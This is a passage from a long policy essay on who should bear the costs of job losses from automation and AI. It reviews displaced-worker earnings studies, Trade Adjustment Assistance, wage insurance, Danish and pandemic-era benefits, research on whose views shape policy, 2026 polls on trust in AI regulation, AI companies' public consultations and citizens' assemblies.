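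In August 1949 one developer, Norbert Wiener, tried to prevent such losses. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A large industrial company had asked him for advice on automatic controls. He believed that a cheap computer connected to sensors and motors could run a car assembly line without workers, and that if existing industry controlled the technology, the resulting unemployment could "only be disastrous". He refused the company's request and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers.

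In his letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, Wiener reasoned that his refusal alone would achieve little because other people would soon have the same idea (Wiener, 1949). He suggested that the union might help to produce the machines itself and secure the profits for workers. He also offered to support suppressing the idea altogether, without payment, if Reuther preferred that. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for a company with an honest labour policy, but he knew of none both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the technology.

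Wiener gave up much more than developers who merely inform the public. He turned down the work and offered to accept a decision he might not have made himself. He also went directly to people whose jobs were at risk instead of waiting for Congress to notice them. But Reuther had no authority over other industries, and most office clerks, who would lose work to computers much sooner than car workers did, were not in a union. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist until an executive at Remington Rand described its UNIVAC computer, which could calculate a payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes.

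The Walter P. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between Wiener and Reuther until 1952. Reuther's union sought protection for workers through bargaining and never made control systems itself. In 1955, Ford agreed to add to the unemployment benefits of workers it laid off. This helped car workers during temporary layoffs, but not people in weaker unions or none.

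Wiener had guessed that a crisis would arrive within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced companies to automate quickly. The Korean War began ten months later, but the crisis did not come on either schedule. His technical forecast was far better than his economic one. Automatic factories arrived slowly, and employers found other work for most people. A government that followed his advice would have prepared for mass unemployment by 1960, which did not occur.

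American unemployment rose to almost 7% in 1961, and many people blamed automation. Congress responded with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which authorised $435 million over three years, mainly to retrain workers whose skills had become obsolete. Unemployment then fell, employers hired many experienced workers without government help, and officials moved much of the money to young people and the poor.

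The economist Orley Ashenfelter later compared the earnings of people who had entered this training in 1964 with those of other workers. Men earned $150 to $500 a year more soon after training, but perhaps half of that gain had disappeared after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gain lasted. These amounts were useful when a typical man earned a few thousand dollars a year. Ashenfelter also noticed that trainees' earnings had dropped just before they enrolled, so part of any later rise might have been a recovery that would have happened without training. This problem has complicated studies of retraining ever since.

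In 1964 Congress also set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. The commission's 1966 report concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and that weak demand explained most of the recent unemployment. It still recommended half a million public service jobs, a minimum income for families, and two years of free education after high school.

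Employers and union leaders had agreed on unusually generous help, but by the time they reported, unemployment was below 4% and Congress had little reason to hurry. President Richard Nixon took up the idea of a minimum income in 1969, for other reasons. His Family Assistance Plan would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income, and added to the earnings of low-paid parents. The House of Representatives passed it in 1970 and again in 1971. Conservatives in the Senate thought it would cost too much and discourage work, while some liberals and welfare campaigners thought the payments were far too low. The Senate abandoned it in 1972.

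Congress did create a national minimum income that year for people who were old, blind or disabled, whom few politicians expected to work. Nixon's plan was about poverty, and a laid-off machinist whose wife had a steady job might have received nothing from it. Its defeat is therefore weaker evidence of a refusal to help people whom machines had replaced than of how a majority that wants a reform can lose it by disagreeing about the amount.

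### How much displaced workers lose

Nobody in the 1960s knew how much a displaced worker lost over a lifetime. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published much better estimates, using Pennsylvania's records of workers' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left during a large cut in its workforce. They compared these workers' earnings with those of similar long-serving workers who kept their jobs.

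Displaced workers' earnings began to fall below what they would otherwise have been about three years before the workers lost their jobs, as troubled companies cut hours and overtime. The gap was widest just after the job loss, and six years later it was still about 25%. Most of the workers had found jobs by then, so even generous unemployment benefits could not have made up the difference.

Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing during those years, which may have made the losses unusually large. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek later found that losses in Connecticut, which had a healthier economy, were about 13% to 15% after six years. Using national data, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost established jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years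 if it was above 8%. These studies cover long-serving workers, so they don't apply to a 24-year-old who loses a job after six months.

Losing a job to a Chinese factory can affect a worker's finances in much the same way as losing it to software, and economists have carefully measured the effects of Chinese competition. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and compared places whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries faced little. To separate the effect of China's growing capacity from any changes in American demand, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States.

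"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, an area's wage and salary income fell by about $549 per adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person. These transfers replaced roughly a tenth of the lost earnings. Most of the increase was in medical, retirement and disability benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had designed for workers displaced by trade, accounted for 23 cents of it.

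The method compares places with one another, so it can't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost. People everywhere bought cheaper clothes and televisions, and some companies sold more to China. Kaldor's argument should work best in this situation, since there were plenty of winners to tax. In a later study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment and incomes in the worst-affected places were still lower in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off.

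### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest any American government has come to putting Kaldor's argument into law. David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed it in 1954 to a commission on trade policy, which rejected it by 16 votes to one. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator, and as president he made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. He argued that people who lost their jobs to imports should not bear the full cost of a policy that benefited the country. Richardson's *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974* lists three purposes for TAA, which are to ease workers' transition, compensate them, and reduce political pressure for protection from imports.

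To qualify for the programme, workers had to prove that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job losses. Officials read this condition so strictly that in more than six years they approved none of the 26 applications they received. They first approved one in November 1969. Unions began to call the programme "burial insurance".

Congress relaxed the conditions in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. They approved help for 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments. His administration, which disliked the programme, also almost closed it without abolishing it, by approving far fewer applications. According to Leibenluft, the share of applications approved fell from 81% in 1980 to less than 15% in each of the next two years.

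Presidents and legislators usually expanded Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) when they needed votes for trade bills. Congress broadened it in 1974 and 2002 in laws that also gave the president new powers to negotiate trade agreements, and in 1993 it added help for workers whose factories moved to Mexico or Canada. The largest modern expansion, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law, opened the programme to service workers and let some people draw income support for up to two and a half years while they trained.

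Congress last renewed TAA in 2015 and let it lapse in 2022, although President Joe Biden had tried to extend it. Between those years, disputes over trade policy, including Donald Trump's changes to it in his first term, prevented any serious effort to improve the programme. TAA's dependence on trade deals is discouraging for people who lose their jobs to AI. A president who wanted lower tariffs had to bargain with legislators, who could demand help for workers in return. A company that wants to release a model needs no vote in Congress, so nobody has a similar chance to demand help for the people the model will replace.

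Since 1 July 2022 the Department of Labor has been unable to certify new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) counts 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it was not allowed to investigate as of 3 March 2025. Many would probably have failed, because anyone can claim that trade caused a layoff. The cut-off also excluded people whose claims officials had already approved. At Electrolux in Tennessee, about 1,925 workers lost their eligibility because they still had their jobs on the day the programme closed.

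Congress gave TAA $466 million for 2023 but only about $29 million for 2024. The Employment and Training Administration's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million, mostly so that states can keep offices ready for people who qualified before July 2022 and have a lifetime right to training. The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill Representative Linda Sánchez published in March, would reopen the programme to new petitions.

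Even before it closed, TAA reached a small share of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese competition eliminated up to 2 million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006, officials certified about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Voters seem to have noticed. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for the president's party more than other job losses did, especially where officials had rejected a larger share of applications for help.

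### Did retraining help the people who got it?

Government evaluators and an independent economist reached very different conclusions about Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), written for the Department of Labor, compared people who used the programme with other unemployed manufacturing workers over four years. For each participant, the evaluators looked for a match in the same or a similar area who was not eligible for TAA but was similar in age, earnings and other recorded characteristics.

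The participants earned less than the comparison group over the four years, mainly because they spent so much of that time in training. *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) estimates a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The participants bore about half of this loss, even after counting the benefits they received. To make up their share by retirement, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year onwards.

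Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used records on about 300,000 displaced workers over 20 years. The department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so workers in the same industry could have different chances of getting help depending on who handled their case. Hyman used these differences to estimate the effect of approval. Workers who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain.

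| | Schochet and colleagues; Dolfin and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Who the comparison group were | Unemployed manufacturing workers who were not eligible | Similar displaced workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Period followed | Four years | Ten years |
| Main result | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant | About $50,000 more in total earnings |
| Does the result subtract the programme's costs? | Yes | No |

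The two headline figures seem to conflict because they measure different things. After subtracting the cost of training, benefits and lost earnings, Hyman estimated a yearly return of 0% to 9.1% on the money spent. That is respectable but modest, and the extra earnings had disappeared by the tenth year. He suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date, because the gains faded only in states where training was brief.

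Bad luck also explains some of the difference. The government study followed people who lost their jobs around 2005 and 2006. Those who trained for two years started looking for work in the worst recession since the 1930s, by which time many in the comparison group had already found jobs. Four years was also a short time to judge courses that could last two years.

The matching also couldn't account for how soon people expected to find work, which official records don't show. People who expect to find a job quickly have little reason to sign up for two years of training. When Dolfin and Schochet limited the comparison group to people who had run out of unemployment benefits, the estimated loss to society fell by about half, to $27,494. The estimate depends too much on the choice of comparison group to be conclusive.

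Hyman's method accounts better for such hidden differences, since workers could not choose their investigator. But it measures the effect only for borderline cases, which a strict investigator would have refused and a lenient one approved. Workers most clearly harmed by import competition may have gained more or less. Longer training probably helped many of the people who received it, which makes the programme's failure to reach most displaced workers look worse.

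### What wage insurance would have paid

A 58-year-old may prefer to take a worse-paid job at once rather than retrain, and from 2002 TAA offered some older workers wage insurance if they did. Under its most recent terms, the insurance paid half the difference between the old and new wages, for up to two years and up to $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job.

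A 55-year-old who went from earning $48,000 at a factory to $36,000 at a warehouse would lose $12,000 a year before tax. If the gap lasted ten years, as the Pennsylvania study suggests it might, she would lose $120,000. The insurance would pay half of her loss, or $6,000 a year, until she reached the $10,000 limit before the end of the second year. It would replace about 8% of her total loss.

| Terms | Total payment | Share of the $120,000 loss |
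|---|---|---|
| Actual terms, aged 50 or over | $10,000 | 8% |
| Actual terms, aged 49 | $0 | 0% |
| Two years, with no limit in dollars | $12,000 | 10% |
| Half of the gap for all ten years | $60,000 | 50% |

Removing the dollar limit would have made little difference, because her losses continued after the payments stopped at two years. The average gain from retraining that Hyman found, $50,000, would have covered about 42% of those losses, though a 55-year-old might have gained less.

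Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared displaced workers just over 50 with those just under. Besides providing a cheque, wage insurance made people 8% to 17% more likely to be working during the first two years and raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000. It also brought in more revenue than it cost. If that result holds more widely, Congress was withholding an inexpensive benefit from everyone under 50.

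### Denmark and the pandemic

Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, but the state does much more for them afterwards. Members of unemployment insurance funds can receive up to 90% of their former pay for two years, although a cap leaves well-paid workers with a much smaller share. The share of national income that Denmark spends on training and helping people find work is more than ten times the American share. To qualify, workers don't have to prove that imports or a machine caused the layoff.

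In 2023 Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied the same method to records from seven European countries. They found that displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest losses, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because Danes and Swedes were more likely to find another job. Danish policy probably helped, as did an economy with many vacancies, but Sweden achieved a similar result with stricter rules on dismissal. Even in Denmark, displaced workers didn't fully recover their losses.

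Danish support has also become less generous. In 2010, during a recession, parliament cut the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two. But it kept the system in place, whereas American workers could not tell from one Congress to the next whether TAA would exist. One likely reason is that Danish benefits are for anyone who loses a job, so most voters can imagine needing them. TAA was for workers displaced by trade, and few Americans worked in factories that competed with imports.

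The United States briefly did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people, who normally get none. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of the people eligible could receive more than they had earned at work. The share of Americans in poverty, counting government aid as income, fell from about 12% in 2019 to less than 8% in 2021.

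Legislators chose a flat $600 partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage. Many people waited weeks for their money, and the Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost at least $100 billion. Legislatures could avoid much of this waste by building a payment system in advance.

The extra $600 expired at the end of July 2020, and Congress did not agree on a smaller replacement until late December. It let the remaining federal programmes end in September 2021, and by 2022 poverty was back above 12%. Congress had acted quickly because millions of people across every district lost their jobs within weeks and could not be blamed for it, and because it expected the emergency to end. Job losses from software may be permanent and may happen one office at a time. Without new legislation,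 people who lose their jobs this way will depend mainly on ordinary unemployment insurance, which most states pay for no more than 26 weeks.

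## Whose wishes policy follows, and whom the public trusts

A developer who leaves a decision to government may describe this as leaving it to the people, which is accurate only if governments usually do what most people want. In 2022, Congress let aid lapse for workers displaced by trade, but that alone doesn't show whether most voters wanted the aid to continue. Political scientists have looked for a more general answer by comparing many opinion polls with what legislators later did.

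### Average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups

The best-known comparison is by Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

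An income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which fits a well-paid professional couple better than the founder of an AI company. Too few very rich people answer polls for researchers to measure their views this way.

| Whose support | Estimated effect when considered alone | Estimated effect when all three are in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
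| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A figure of 0.64 means that the estimated chance of a policy's adoption rises by 64 percentage points as a group's support goes from the lowest level in the data to the highest. Average citizens' views predict policy fairly well on their own, mainly because middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Once the model includes affluent people's views, average citizens' views add almost nothing to its predictions. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". They also estimated that business groups had nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups, which is one reason to watch the AI industry's political spending.

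American government also makes any change difficult. Even when 80% of the public favoured a proposal, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. Some proposals to regulate AI are now at least that popular, but Congress may still not pass them.

### The critics and the replies

The model can separate the influence of the two income groups only through proposals on which they differ. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got the outcome they wanted in 53% of these cases and the middle group in 47%. With so few cases, that gap could easily be chance.

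Bashir (2015) makes a similar count and also argues that Gilens and Page's main test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. Critics also note that their full model explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals the government adopted.

A model can correctly compare two groups even if it leaves out elections, recessions, scandals and the many other things that affect whether a bill passes, so the 7% is less damaging than it looks. But the figure means nobody should use the model to predict what Congress will do with a particular AI bill.

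The near-even split is a better objection, but counting majorities ignores how far apart the groups are. A proposal that 51% of one group and 49% of the other support counts as a disagreement, just like one that divides them sharply. In earlier work, Gilens looked at proposals on which the groups' support differed by at least ten points and found that policy followed the views of the affluent but not those of the middle group.

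Peter Enns offered a different defense of American democracy, arguing that the rich and the middle class mostly rank policies in the same order, so a government that listened only to the rich would still end up close to what the middle class wants. Gilens replied that such "democracy by coincidence" isn't enough, because it doesn't protect people when their interests diverge from those of richer people. His reply is strong in the case of displaced workers, whose interests may diverge from those of the people who profit from displacing them.

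The claim that average citizens have no influence therefore goes further than the evidence. The weaker claim that affluent people have more influence is better supported, partly because researchers have found similar patterns in Europe. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared hundreds of German policy proposals from 1980 to 2013 with the views of different social groups, and found that policy was closer to what better-off people wanted. Wouter Schakel reached much the same conclusion about nearly 300 proposals in the Netherlands. Private donations are a much smaller part of politics in both countries than in the United States, so campaign money can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that most legislators have university degrees and live much as affluent voters do. Researchers still disagree about the size of the advantage. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell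 compared many countries and concluded that the rich have only "a slight edge".

All of these studies measure correlation. Policy may match affluent people's views because legislators listen to them, or because affluent people follow politics closely and come to support what their party's leaders already intend to do. The same experts may also persuade both legislators and affluent people, as economists probably did with free trade. The studies also leave out proposals that no pollster asked about, so they can't measure a lobby's success in keeping an idea off the agenda. But a displaced worker is worse off if policy leans towards richer people's wishes, whatever the cause.

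For AI, this evidence raises more concern about distributional risks than about safety. A catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, so both groups have similar reasons to want it prevented, although business lobbies may not. Affluent taxpayers would pay much of the cost of helping displaced workers, and in the past they have been less keen on redistribution than poorer people. They could become more supportive if AI threatens well-paid lawyers and programmers as well as clerks. Clerks would gain if legislators responded with a benefit for everyone who loses a job, but not if lawyers won rules that protected only their own profession.

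### Americans distrust government and want it to regulate

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 39% said neither, 23% the Democrats and 21% the Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Yet about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers.

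The Pew Research Center asked a larger sample, 5,119 adults, about institutions instead of parties on 17–23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, compare the answers with those from 2024:

| Share with not too much confidence, or none, in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
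| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The party columns include independents who lean towards each party. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and Democrats lost confidence in the government while Republicans gained some. Many people were evidently judging the president as well as the government's ability to regulate, and their answers could reverse again after the next change of power. But partisanship can't fully explain the lack of confidence, since most people in both parties lacked it in 2026.

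Wording may matter too. In March 2025 Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, not the US government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% had at least some trust and 47% had little or none, a much more even split. The parties already differed, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats having some trust (The Next Web, 2026). Some people may have been thinking of American courts, companies or universities as well as officials, though opinion could also have changed in the eleven months between the two surveys.

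Low confidence hasn't made people want less regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, asking whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% answered too little and 8% too much. Many people who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country also wanted more regulation. When the centre asked again in June and July, 68% answered too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The overall rise was within the margin of error, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

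Annenberg's spring survey overlapped with Pew's. Different people answered, but if both figures are right for the whole public, 67% and 65% add up to 132%, so at least 32% of Americans both had little confidence in the government to regulate AI and thought it had regulated too little. The same arithmetic gives at least 51% for Democrats.

Someone can want a government to regulate without having confidence in it, because wanting regulation is a view about what the government ought to do, and confidence is a prediction about how well it will do it. A tenant can think the city's fire inspectors are lazy and still not want the landlord to inspect the building himself.

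### Who should have the final say

People trust AI companies' leaders even less than they trust government, although pollsters have asked about the two in different ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% had some or a lot of trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

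On 18–19 June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when the government and companies disagree over AI safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Of these polls, this one comes closest to asking whether developers should defer to the government.

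A different list of answers can make companies look much more popular. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). The three government options together drew 61%, so the poll doesn't show that voters prefer self-regulation, though a company could quote it to claim that. Annenberg found a clearer preference when it offered only two levels of government, with 52% wanting the federal government to take the lead, 15% the states, and the rest unsure.

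Many people would rather have independent experts than the government test AI systems for safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked who should do this testing before release and allowed more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72%, the government by 48% and each company by 37%. This fits with Americans' general view of scientists, since about three quarters told Pew in October 2024 that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But independent experts can't test a private model unless the company lets them in or a law makes it do so. In practice, independent testing also depends on legislators, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards.

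A poll that mentions no drawbacks to rules reveals little about how firmly people support them. Quinnipiac's question, which found 86% support, included the words "even if it slows down AI development". In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. These are better questions, though most people would not notice any loss from slower progress this year. AP-NORC's question about protecting workers didn't specify a measure or a tax to pay for it. A voter could think protecting workers is extremely important and still oppose wage insurance, as many legislators have.

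People also know little about the details. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to answer. They are still wary of companies' proposals. Asked about rules that AI companies had suggested for their industry, 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves and 9% mainly to protect the public. People seem confident about the general direction policy should take but have little idea which bill would achieve it, so legislators, and anyone who lobbies them, have a lot of freedom to shape the details.

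The two parties may find it easier to agree on AI than on other subjects. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight areas of policy. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 percentage points.

### Trust in other countries

People elsewhere are often more confident in their governments than Americans are. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, including 89% in India, while a median of 32% had little or none, according to the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

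These figures measure how much the public trusts institutions to regulate AI, not whether that trust is deserved. India had no general AI law when Pew asked. The European Union had one of the world's most extensive, yet a median of only 54% in the nine member countries surveyed trusted the EU to regulate AI. High trust may reflect a popular government or optimism about technology more than a judgement about regulation.

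Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, and more of them expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the US to regulate AI responsibly. The 2026 survey covered more countries, so this doesn't show that China's reputation improved. But it gives some reason to doubt that people around the world would accept rules from a group of Western democracies, such as the joint oversight that Amodei has suggested.

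### When companies consult the public

If people distrust both companies and governments, a developer might ask the public directly. Facebook tried this long before the AI companies did. In 2009 it began letting users vote on some policy changes, and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted on a plan that included abolishing the votes, and about 88% opposed it. But reaching the 30% threshold would have taken about 300 million voters, so the company treated the result as advice and abolished the votes.

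In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI model should behave. On Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's, the participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the rules that had support across different groups of voters, and turned them into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas matched the constitution Anthropic's staff had already written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

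Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But Anthropic chose the question, recruited people who already knew something about AI, and decided what to do with the result. It kept its own constitution, though in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the version used for its Claude 3 models.

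Keeping only the statements that different groups support stops one faction from imposing its views on the others. It also discards the questions people disagree on, and settling those is much of what political institutions are for. Anthropic didn't ask its thousand participants to agree on who should pay when an AI puts someone out of work, which would be harder than agreeing that an AI should be honest.

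In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to design experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the results would not bind it, at least at first. Almost 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI later set up its own team to build on the experiments, and in 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then changed some passages, but its staff decided which suggestions to adopt.

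Both companies learned something and made small changes. Neither gave up the power to say no, so they consulted the public but did not defer to it. They also assumed the product would be built, which is Lovely's objection to the whole industry. A company could go further by promising in advance to accept the result on a specific question, such as whether to release a particular kind of product, though Facebook's example shows that a company can later withdraw such a promise.

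### Citizens' assemblies

Governments have run more ambitious versions called citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and make recommendations. Members are usually chosen partly by lottery so that they resemble the population.

| Assembly | Members | Who could overrule it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004, on the voting system | 160 | Voters, in a referendum that needed 60% support | 57.7% voted for the assembly's proposal, so it failed |
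| Ireland, 2016–17, on abortion | 99 | Parliament, then voters | 66% voted in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban |
| France, 2019–20, on climate change | 150 | The president and parliament | Parliament enacted some of the 149 proposals, often in weaker form |
| Taiwan, 2024, on false information and fraud online | About 450 | Ministers and parliament | Parliament passed a law that makes platforms verify advertisers |

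None of these assemblies could make law alone. They had the most effect where officials had committed to a next step or already wanted to act. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the French members' proposals "without a filter", then rejected three of them at once. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Taiwan's ministers were already under pressure over fraudulent advertisements that used fake videos of celebrities, so they might have proposed a similar law anyway.

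Assemblies can overcome one weakness of polls, because members have time to learn. Someone who tells Verasight she doesn't know enough about a dispute to judge it might form a considered opinion after four weekends with experts from both sides. But the organisers choose the question and the witnesses, and many people they invite decline, so those who attend may be unusually interested in politics.

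Timing is a further difficulty with AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI. Their recommendations were not binding, and European negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the EU's AI law the previous December. Ireland did much better by holding its assembly before parliament drafted anything. Even so, just over 19 months passed between the assembly's first meeting and the referendum, which is quick for a constitutional change but long enough for an AI company to release several new models.

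## Plans for job losses from AI, and what governments have done

Anthropic asked a thousand Americans how an AI should behave, but not who should support people who lose their jobs to AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on that question, most of which need legislation. How much legislators have to do depends on how many jobs AI is eliminating, which economists still dispute.

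### Few layoffs, but fewer first jobs

AI had not caused mass layoffs by late 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), which used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, also found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in work that people use AI to automate.

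Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys and after accounting for education. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there take longer to find work. But *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the overall fall in job finding since mid-2023 to workers with less exposure to AI. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career,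 but nobody has established by how much.

Forecasts differ even more. In May 2025 Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that his company's economist, Peter McCrory, had seen no significant effect from AI on the American labour market by July 2026. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, and they expect most of the effect after 2027, especially in a recession.

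Unemployment insurance is a poor fit for the present problem because it generally requires a work history, which people who have never been hired don't have. The unemployment rate can also be misleading. It fell in November because many people stopped looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. If all of them had still been looking, the rate would have been about 4.6%. Many had probably retired or left the country, but a plan triggered by a rise in the unemployment rate could still start too late.

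### OpenAI's wealth fund and automatic benefits

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, invites people to refine its proposals or "choose among [them] through the democratic process". This is a fairly clear statement of deference, though offering a list of ideas commits the company to less than supporting a particular bill would.

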